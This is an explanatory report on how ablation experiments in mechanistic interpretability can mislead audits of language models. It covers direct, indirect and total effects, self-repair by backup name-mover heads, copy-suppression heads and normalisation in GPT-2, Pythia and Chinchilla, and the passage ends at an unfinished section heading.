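# How isolating a component of a language model can mislead an audit

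## What does it mean to isolate a component of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand, and its makers cannot simply read it to learn how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what such a program computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's usual procedure, in which researchers split the network into parts, study the parts in isolation, propose a function for each and then test the proposal.

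Suppose a model occasionally produces toxic text, and one of its attention heads, a small part of the network, is unusually active whenever it does. An auditor wants to know whether the head helps produce the toxic text or is active for some unrelated reason. This question is practical, since *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) lists the suppression of toxic outputs through selected heads among the field's successes. The answer might also go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

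Observing an attention head is not enough to determine what it does. Each head produces a visible map of which words it draws on, and early researchers hoped these maps would show this. According to Kadem and Zheng, experimenters then found that very different maps could lead to the same prediction, and that deleting a heavily weighted word often changed little while deleting a lightly weighted one sometimes ruined the output. Researchers therefore began to change or disable parts of the model during a run and measure the effect on the output. Most of what they have learned about the reliability of such tests comes from models with between 124 million parameters (GPT-2 small) and about 7 billion. The strongest current models are far larger, and the reliability figures may not apply to them.

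### The parts of a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token position. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result back to it. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and much later work relies on it.

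Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query, compares the query with a key from that position and every earlier one, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values at those positions to the stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a layer of neurons with a nonlinear response and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so it has 144 heads in all. In this report, a component is any part that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

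After the last layer the model normalises the stream, which means that it divides the vector by a measure of the vector's own size. It then multiplies by a matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A final function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out these steps for a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. With the starting vector included, the logits at the final position are

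logits = (z⁰ + a¹ + m¹ + a² + m² + … + aᴸ + mᴸ) · G · W / σ

Here z⁰ is the starting vector, aˡ is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads in layer l, mˡ is the output of that layer's MLP block, G is a learned rescaling, W is the unembedding matrix and σ is the size of the summed vector. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts an average and adds a learned constant, but this does not affect the argument.

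If σ stays fixed, the logits are a sum with one term per component. The terms are not independent, even though the sum makes each component's contribution look easy to read off. What a head in layer 10 adds depends on the state of the stream at that point, which includes everything the earlier layers have added. Removing a term from the sum may therefore change the later terms.

### Naming the right person

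The standard test case is a simple grammatical task called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". They built their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

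Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here Mary minus John. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a positive value means that the model gives Mary the higher probability. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two 99.3% of the time, but a model can still rank another word above both names. The right name's probability averaged 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent audit of the same model, reports 79.7% accuracy on the task. The logit difference is useful for studying components because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out and because, with σ held fixed, the difference is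 a sum of component contributions, just as the logits are.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in the model that together do something close to this. Duplicate-token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from John. The name-mover heads then draw on the remaining name and copy it into the output. The three name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then by head, both counted from zero. The researchers checked the copying separately by computing what each of these heads would output if it drew on a given name alone. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared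 with less than 20% for an average head.

These 26 heads are an example of a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The role labels are the researchers' interpretation, and a head may well do other things in other contexts. Sharkey and colleagues note that single heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things.

### Reading, removing and keeping

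Take head 9.9 and ask how much it contributes to "Mary". A researcher can go about this in three ways.

One is to leave the model alone and read the head's own term in the sum. If h is the head's output at the last position, its contribution to the logit difference is

h · G · (W[Mary] − W[John]) / σ

where W[Mary] and W[John] are the parts of the unembedding matrix that belong to the two names, and σ keeps the value it had in the ordinary run. This is the head's direct effect: what it contributes to the output with every other component's output held fixed. It is cheap to compute and exact as far as it goes. But it leaves out everything the head does by way of other components. A duplicate-token head at the second "John" writes into the stream of that token and not into the stream at the end of the sentence, so its direct effect on the next word is zero, however much the task depends on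 it. McGrath and colleagues found the same blindness on a larger scale in Chinchilla 7B, where removing an early layer had a large effect on the output even though the layer contributed almost nothing to the logits directly.

Published figures for the direct effect do not all measure quite the same thing. Wang and colleagues found the name-movers with a method that holds all the other attention heads fixed but lets the MLP blocks and the normalisation respond, so part of the effect they report as direct is indirect under the stricter definition.

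The second way is to take the head out and run the model. In practice nobody can leave a hole in the sum, so the researcher replaces the head's output with another value, an operation known as ablation, and lets all later components respond as they will. The change in the output is the head's total effect. Several replacement values are in use:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of prompts.
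- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on another prompt.
- Counterfactual ablation is resample ablation with a matched prompt that differs only in what the task depends on, such as the store sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice.
- Optimal ablation puts in the constant that harms the model's performance least.

The choice can change the verdict on a component, so a total effect means little until one knows which replacement produced it.

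The third way turns the experiment around. Instead of removing one component from a working model, the researcher keeps a whole circuit and ablates everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, put this as a formula. For a circuit C and a prompt x,

circuit output = model(x | do(a = ã)) for every component a outside C

where ã is the replacement value and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by force. If the remainder still prefers Mary by nearly as much as the full model does, the circuit is faithful: it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. A common score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

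The three procedures test different things. Reading a component examines the model as it normally runs. Removing a component tests whether the altered model still works. Keeping only a circuit tests whether a few components are enough when most of the model is disabled. An auditor who reports that a head "matters" should say which of these they mean.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

The vocabulary comes from the statistics of cause and effect, particularly the work of Judea Pearl. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, uses the standard example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill may promote clots directly, but it also reduces them by preventing pregnancy, which promotes clots. A doctor who wants to know what the pill does to the blood needs the direct effect, because the total effect combines both routes and depends on how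 likely the women are to become pregnant.

McGrath and colleagues carry these ideas over to language models. Let u be the prompt, Y the output measure (here the logit difference), Z the output of the component under study and M the outputs of all the other components. In the ordinary run Z has the value z and M has the value m(u). Ablation replaces z with z′. Then:

Total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

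Direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Indirect effect = Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u)

The total effect is the change in score when the experimenter changes Z and lets the rest of the model change in response. The direct effect is the change in score when the experimenter changes Z but holds every other component at its output from the ordinary run. The indirect effect is the change in score when Z keeps its ordinary value and the other components take the values m̃ that they would have had if Z had changed. Ablating a component that helps with the task lowers the score, so these effects are negative, and "larger" and "smaller" refer to the size of the drop.

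In medicine the last two quantities are hard to measure because, as Pearl points out, one would have to observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. With a language model, a researcher can measure them by running the same prompt twice, storing every intermediate value and putting back whichever ones the definition calls for.

It matters at what level one holds the other variables. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) distinguishes the natural direct effect, in which they stay at the level they had before the change, from a controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter picks the level:

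E(Y | do(X = 1, M = m)) − E(Y | do(X = 0, M = m))

Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and a treatment that works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, the treatment has no direct effect; this is the natural direct effect. If everyone is prescribed aspirin, the treatment does have a direct effect, which is a controlled one. Measuring a head's contribution in an ordinary run gives a natural effect. Ablating everything outside a circuit is closer to measuring a controlled effect, because the researcher chooses the values at which most of the model is fixed. A head can look useless in that test simply because something it works with is missing.

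In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, as Pearl shows. A transformer is not linear, but the effects of ablating a single component would still add up if σ stayed fixed, because the total change in the logits would be the change in that component's term plus the changes in all later terms. Ablation does change σ, so the sum of the direct and indirect effects differs slightly from the total.

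The remainder can be far from small when the cause under study is a change of prompt and the head is only one of the routes by which that change reaches the output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse this case. The residual stream carries information past every head, so each head has a bypass, and the later layers combine what the head adds with what the bypass carries. For head 9.9 they compared two experiments. Inserting the head's normal output into a run on a prompt with three unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average. Taking that output away from a normal run, and putting the three-name output in its place, lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The head and the swapped values are the same in both experiments, and only the state of the rest of the model differs. (Their name for the second quantity is the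 head's "natural indirect effect", because they count from the prompt. Counted from the head, it is the head's total effect.)

### Why removal ought to do more damage than reading suggests

One would naturally expect a useful component's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect. Ablation deletes the component's own term from the sum, which removes the direct effect. Later components may also have relied on the deleted output, and they should do worse without it. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference itself and supplies information that lets a later head add another 1.0. The first head's direct effect is 2.0, but ablating it should reduce the logit difference by 3.0.

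The argument assumes that the indirect effect points the same way as the direct one, but Pearl's pill example shows that it need not. If the later head instead adds 1.5 more than before when the component is removed, the total drop is only 0.5, and an auditor who relied on removal alone would mistake a major contributor for a minor one. McGrath and colleagues tested the assumption on Chinchilla 7B with factual prompts, ablating a whole layer of attention heads or an MLP block at a time. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect of the ablation. The name-mover heads in GPT-2 small behave the same way. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three at once in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The drop was small because of self-repair, in which later parts of the model restore some of the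 direct effect that the ablation removed.

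## How much of a removed component's effect does the model restore?

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking that they had not missed any heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit. They had already found several copies of most kinds of head, so they ablated the three name-mover heads together to see whether there were more. To their surprise, the model still did the task, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the output, this time in the ablated model, and found other heads performing the same function as the name-movers. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name-mover heads.

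In the intact model, only four of the eight backup heads behave much like the primary name-movers. Two others draw on both names equally and copy both, and the remaining two tend to copy the wrong name. In the remeasurement by Gong and colleagues, the backups together already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation, and 1.68 after the three primary heads were ablated. The logit difference fell by only 0.28, or 11%, about a quarter of what the backups gained.

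A rise in the backups' contribution does not prove that the rise preserved the model's performance on the task. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the primary heads again while holding the backups at their outputs from an ordinary run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, which suggests that other parts of the model made up some of the difference.

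Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They left open whether anything similar happens on other tasks.

### Whole layers in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues answered both points by testing Chinchilla 7B. The model was trained without dropout and still compensated for removed components, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. The prompts were 1,209 factual statements cut off before the answer, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the logit of the intact model's most probable token, minus the average logit across the vocabulary.

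For each prompt they recorded the direct effect of every layer in an ordinary run. They then resample-ablated one layer, drawing on 15 other prompts from the collection, and recorded the direct effects of the later layers again. Single replacements gave erratic results, but on average they brought the ablated layer's own direct effect close to zero. The compensation is the sum of what the later layers gained:

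compensation = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it), over all later layers

This sum is zero if nothing compensates for the ablation, and it equals the ablated layer's original direct effect if the later layers compensate fully.

The model restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. When a layer that had added 2 logits was removed, the later layers typically restored about 1.4, so the output fell by about 0.6. A regression of compensation on direct effect had a slope below one for every attention layer past the thirteenth, which means the restoration was incomplete in those layers.

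The paper's most striking number, 92%, is the share of the prompt-to-prompt variation in the later layers' response that the regression accounts for at layer 23 of 32. It is easy to misread as the share of the loss that the later layers restore, but it measures how predictable their response is. A model that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would score 100%.

The relation did not hold in the early layers, which have almost no direct effect to restore, or in the last layers, which have few layers after them that could compensate for the removal.

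The experiment is coarse because it ablates a whole attention layer, which contains many heads that may be unrelated. It also covers only one kind of prompt and tracks only what reaches the logits. The ablated layer may also have supplied information to later components, and McGrath and colleagues note that their data do not show whether the model replaces that information.

### Single heads on ordinary text

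Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed two of these restrictions. They ablated one attention head at a time, and they used general text from the Pile, the collection on which the Pythia family of models was trained. For the Pythia models and the two smallest GPT-2 models they ran a million tokens. For others, including Llama-7B, they ran fewer. Their method was resample ablation with unrelated text, and their measure was the logit of the token that actually came next. They defined

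self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

where Δ stands for the value after the ablation minus the value before it. Output from unrelated text hardly ever favours the right token, so the head's direct effect drops to about zero and its change is roughly minus the original value. Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the model has restored 60% of the loss.

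In the vocabulary of causal effects this is the total effect minus the direct effect, which makes it nearly the same thing as the indirect effect. The word "repair" adds a judgement about its sign and size. For the same head, the possible outcomes are these:

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | The model restores nothing |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | The model restores 60% |
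| +0.1 | 0.6 | The response overshoots, and the model does better without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components also get worse |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage and set it aside. (For a head that pushes against the right token the signs reverse.)

An attention head matters on only a few tokens, so one study averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model made up for some of the effect lost when the head was removed. The repair was usually incomplete and left a small but noticeable loss. Some repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation can respond. The plots showed that the amount of repair varied too much between heads to support a general rule, such as a fixed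 percentage restored for late heads.

### Why an average can mislead

The variation within a single head is just as large. For four heads of Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens individually. On average, the model seems to compensate for the removal of heads 22.11 and 20.6, but the results vary widely between tokens. On some the model restored almost nothing, and on others the logit rose above its original value. Head 20.14 often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect was a poor predictor of what removing the head would do. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same lack of correlation in many layers when they removed whole layers, so it isn't only a result of that cruder method.

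An average of 60% can therefore mean that the model always restores 60% of a removed head's effect, or that it restores all of the effect on some prompts and almost none on others. In the second case, an auditor who tested only prompts where the model restores the whole effect would conclude that the head is unimportant, even if it normally contributes most to the behavior being tested.

Measuring self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect adds another problem, because direct effects are often tiny. If a head contributes 0.01 to a token's logit and the logit happens to rise by 0.1 after the ablation, self-repair comes to 1,100% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the tokens with large direct effects and, for some estimates, capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. They acknowledge that the cap makes the averages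 harder to interpret. One capped average came to about 30%, which could mean that the mechanism restores 30% of the effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of the tokens and nothing on the rest.

They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to follow simple rules. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. They worked with four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and asked them whether simple factual statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. They did not simply delete these neurons' output. They moved it by degrees from its normal value towards the value it has on the opposite statement, and measured how much each of a set of later units contributed at every step:

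contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the opposite verdict. "Own" is the unit's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, meaning that they contributed less against the verdict (or more for it) as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well.

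On this view, the model responds regularly to ablations that are themselves irregular, because zero, mean and resample ablation each change a component's output by an uncontrolled amount that differs from prompt to prompt. This may well explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda saw. But Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over several hundred prompts, so a straight line does not show that the response on any one prompt is predictable. They also studied only one task and chose later units whose outputs correspond to words about truth and falsity. Their result is evidence that repair is at least partly regular, but it does not provide a percentage that an auditor could use to correct for it.

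### Larger and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on model size in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They compared six Pythia models on the task of naming the right person. The models ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they identified the heads that find the right name and copy it, which correspond roughly to name-movers, and set the strongest to zero.

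Removing the same number of heads from each model makes the comparison unfair because the heads contribute different amounts. When ten heads were removed, the share restored fell from about 80% in the smallest model to about 29% in the largest, but the direct effect removed ranged from 1.3 to 3.7 logits. Gupta and colleagues therefore also adjusted the ablation until each model lost a direct effect of about 0.8 logits, then measured the result on 2,000 new prompts. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

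| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Change in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three small models did slightly better after losing heads that favour the right answer, while most of the damage remained in the three large ones. This is only weak evidence that self-repair fades as models grow and that the problem will therefore disappear with scale. Most of the change falls between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the two largest models hardly differ. The table also covers only one task and one training run per size.

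Backups can also be active when the figure is low. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the combined contribution of the remaining attention heads rose by only 0.07 logits. Yet when Gupta and colleagues fixed the 34 heads whose responses had best offset the damage at their ordinary outputs, the damage grew by 0.30 logits. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that responses that reduce the damage and responses that add to it largely cancel in the sum. The larger model also has more active backups than the 1-billion-parameter model, where a single head accounted for nearly all of the response that offset the damage.

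Self-repair can also occur when components are damaged but not removed. In the same work, Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten of the heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, with deliberately poor settings, which left the heads running but damaged. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so the model had restored about two thirds of the loss.

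Newer models may also differ from GPT-2 in a way that affects how to interpret a restored share. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models show no such pattern. Patrawala and colleagues did not measure self-repair, but if the next layer always cancels part of a component's output, the direct effect overstates what the component achieves in the intact model. Removing the component also removes the cancellation, and the formula counts this as repair.

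Published measurements of the share restored appear to stop at 12 billion parameters. For the strongest current models there is no figure.

### Can circuit discovery tolerate imperfect repair?

Rushing and Nanda suggest that this restoration may not be a serious problem for researchers looking for a circuit, who need to know only which components belong in it, not the exact size of each effect. A few components also matter far more than all the others, so the same ones would rank highest even if the measured effects were much smaller.

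The argument is easy to put in numbers. Let a component have direct effect d, let the model restore a share r of it, and let the researcher keep every component whose removal costs more than some threshold t. The component stays in the circuit as long as

(1 − r) · d > t

If the model restores 70% of a removed component's direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues found in middle layers, any component whose direct effect is more than about 3.3 times the threshold still passes. A component with a direct effect ten times the threshold passes until the model restores 90%.

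Some components do stand out this clearly. Rushing and Nanda note that induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict whatever followed it, do not seem to undergo self-repair. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports a consistent result for Llama 3 70B. On tasks the model had to learn from examples in the prompt, its average accuracy fell from 81% to below 1% without its induction heads, but only to 78% when random heads were removed. Llama 3 70B is far larger than any model in the repair measurements, yet its remaining components did not preserve its accuracy. But the experiment recorded only accuracy, so one cannot calculate a restored share from it. It also removed the induction heads as a group, so it does not show what would happen if the model lost only one.

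The reassurance depends on r staying well below one, and Rushing and Nanda warn that it may not on narrow sets of prompts. This exception is serious because circuit researchers nearly always work with such sets. On the name task, the three smallest Pythia models restored more than the full effect of the ablated heads. Any threshold above zero would have excluded those heads from the circuit, although they were among the strongest direct contributors to the right answer.

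Uneven repair can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 1.0, of which the model restores 90%, and another has a direct effect of 0.3, of which it restores nothing. Ablation would show an effect of 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Rushing and Nanda expect such errors mainly among borderline components, but the variation they found between heads is large enough to affect others too. Auditors also often need the size of an effect, such as how much of a model's toxic output depends on a certain head, and ablation can misstate that size even when it correctly identifies the head as important.

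The heavy-tail argument applies least well to the backups. It concerns components whose effect shrinks but remains visible, whereas a backup may have almost no effect until the primary heads are gone. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name-movers and the eight backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Testing these heads separately and adding up the results would have accounted for little more than half of that damage.

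## Which parts of the model do the compensating?

A later component can make up for a removed one by pushing harder towards the answer or by pushing less against it. The formula for self-repair adds the two together, because it records only how much the later contributions rise. McGrath and colleagues separate them with a pair of toy functions. Let u be the input, let an early component pass it on unchanged, so that x = u, and let the output be

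y = x + f(x, u)

where f is what the later components add. In the erasing version, f = −x. In the replacing version, f is 0 as long as x = u, and it becomes u otherwise. With u = 2, the values are:

| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing, ordinary run | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasing, x set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing, ordinary run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Replacing, x set to 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both versions, and f rises by 2 in both, so a removal test cannot tell them apart. Yet in the replacing version the early component normally produces the whole output, while in the erasing version it achieves nothing on balance. The difference is visible before any ablation, in the ordinary value of f, which is −2 for an eraser and 0 for a replacement. (McGrath and colleagues call only the replacing function "self-repair", but measurements of self-repair include both.)

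When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 from Chinchilla 7B, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token, and several MLP blocks that had pushed against that token pushed less. The balance between these two responses depended on which layer they removed. For early layers, most of the response came from later attention layers. By layer 22 the MLP blocks mattered more, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP blocks that stopped pushing against the token. The response was also most predictable at layer 23, so the most regular compensation in this model comes from MLP blocks pushing less against the token, not from one layer taking over from another.

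### Backup heads

The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small come closest to replacing the removed component. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out from the model's weights how a name-mover's output affects the attention of later heads. Once a name-mover has copied "Mary" into the residual stream, a backup head draws less on "Mary". Removing the name-movers ends this inhibition, so the backup head draws on the name again and copies it, which looks like an emergency response.

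It is less clear which part of the name-movers' output inhibits the backup heads. When McDougall and colleagues deleted only the part that raises Mary's logit from what the later heads received, most backup heads hardly changed, so the inhibition must depend largely on something else that the name-movers write.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the removal of the name-movers. They are in the same layer as name-movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before name-mover 10.0. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the removal cannot affect the output of these two. Wang and colleagues listed them because they chose heads by the size of their direct effect after the removal, whether or not it had grown.

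"Backup" also describes a head's role in one task rather than a fixed type of head. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup name-movers sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed from the model. The backups also began to copy names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name-movers normally receive.

Real backups respond gradually, unlike the toy function, which switches sharply. As Gong and colleagues removed more of the name-movers, the backups contributed more. Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened a signal to see how later units respond, and repeated the experiment on the name circuit. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven responded linearly, all contributing more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation only releases an opposition that was already there, rather than switching anything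 on.

The straight line is good evidence against a switch, but it does not show that these heads contributed negatively to the right answer in the intact model. In the formula contribution = own + γλ, λ is 1 in the ordinary run and 0 when the signal is gone. A head with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the ordinary run and 2 without the signal, like the replacing function. A head with own = 0 and γ = −2 contributes −2 and then 0, like the erasing function. Both have the same slope, so the slope cannot distinguish them. The backups as a group favoured the right name by 0.57 in the intact model, so they should not be called erasers.

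### Erasure and its release

Rushing and Nanda give an example of erasure. An early component adds x to a token's logit, and a later component responds by adding −0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel and its −0.7x disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Since the early component's direct effect was x, the formula counts the remaining 0.7x as self-repair, although no other component has taken over its work.

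This compensation depends on the later component responding to the earlier one. If both instead respond separately to something further upstream, removing the earlier component leaves the −0.7x in place, and the logit falls by the full x. An auditor who sees a positive and a negative contribution in an ordinary run cannot tell which case applies without intervening.

Some attention heads act as erasers, lowering the logits of tokens that earlier components predict. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that consistently push against the right name, even though they are part of the circuit that solves the task. McDougall and colleagues explained this behaviour by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. In response to this prediction, head 10.7 attends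 to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

They checked each step in the weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7%, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. When they ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium but did not trace the mechanism in larger models.

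On the name task, the best-known example of self-repair, these heads suppress the right answer. The name-movers write "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 then push "Mary" down, though not by enough to change the model's choice. Without the name-movers there is less to suppress, so the two heads push less. McDougall and colleagues divided the total rise in later heads' contributions among the individual heads, and 39% of it came from these two heads suppressing less.

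The two suppressing heads also hide each other's effect. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress. If a researcher ablates 10.7 alone, 11.10 suppresses more, so an auditor who tested only 10.7 would underestimate how much 10.7 suppresses.

Single neurons can also compensate by suppressing the right token less. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP block, and looked for the neuron in that block that did most to offset the loss. On most tokens, that neuron had been suppressing the right token and did so less after the ablation, even though the block as a whole nearly always favoured the right token. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet when the researchers ablated one late head, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct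 effect on more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most.

These figures make the repair look simpler than it is. The researchers picked the most helpful neuron separately for each token, after seeing the results. About 40% of the neurons in the block also shifted slightly, but in both directions, so the shifts largely cancelled out. The helpful neurons vary from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens, so an auditor cannot identify the erasure neurons once and allow for the same ones on every prompt.

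### Normalisation

In the Pythia models, only the final normalisation can respond when a researcher ablates a head in the last layer. Before the ablation, a token's logit is its score from the stream divided by σ, the size of the stream. Afterwards the score has changed by the head's part, and the model divides by a new size, σ′. Rushing and Nanda derive from this that

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · Δdirect effect

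The direct effect here uses the original σ. If the ablation shrinks the stream, σ/σ′ is greater than 1, and the model scales up everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the direct effect changes by −0.5. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31

The head contributed 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.31, so a 2% change of scale offsets 38% of the expected drop. If the stream shrinks by 5%, the ratio is about 1.053 and the logit does not fall. Rushing and Nanda found that removing a last-layer head can shrink the stream by around 5%.

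The stream usually shrinks because the components' outputs tend to point in similar directions. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the total, and a substitute from unrelated text is unlikely to point that way. The effect should be strongest where the head clearly pushes towards the right token, since other components probably do too.

The kind of ablation matters as well. For head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 this often:

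| Ablation | Share of tokens with σ/σ′ above 1 |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Rushing and Nanda chose this head because it shows the effect well. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts. But zero ablation can have drastic effects. For another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, it sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to that logit.

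In one place, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for about 30% of a head's direct effect. In another, they estimate that it accounts for up to 30% of the self-repair, and they do not always say which they mean. For a head with a direct effect of 1.0 and total repair of 0.6, the first would be 0.30 and the second up to 0.18. The figure is also a capped average, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

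Other experiments found a smaller role for normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed on the name task, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. One reason may be that the effect was measured by the difference between the two names' logits. A change of scale multiplies that difference, which averages 3.56, so a ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.07. In the true-or-false experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. They had replaced a neuron's value with the one it takes on the opposite statement, and this does not necessarily shrink the stream.

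Normalisation also cannot restore lost information. Apart from a learned constant in some models, it multiplies all the logits by the same factor. This makes the model more confident in its top answer but cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### Redistribution inside attention

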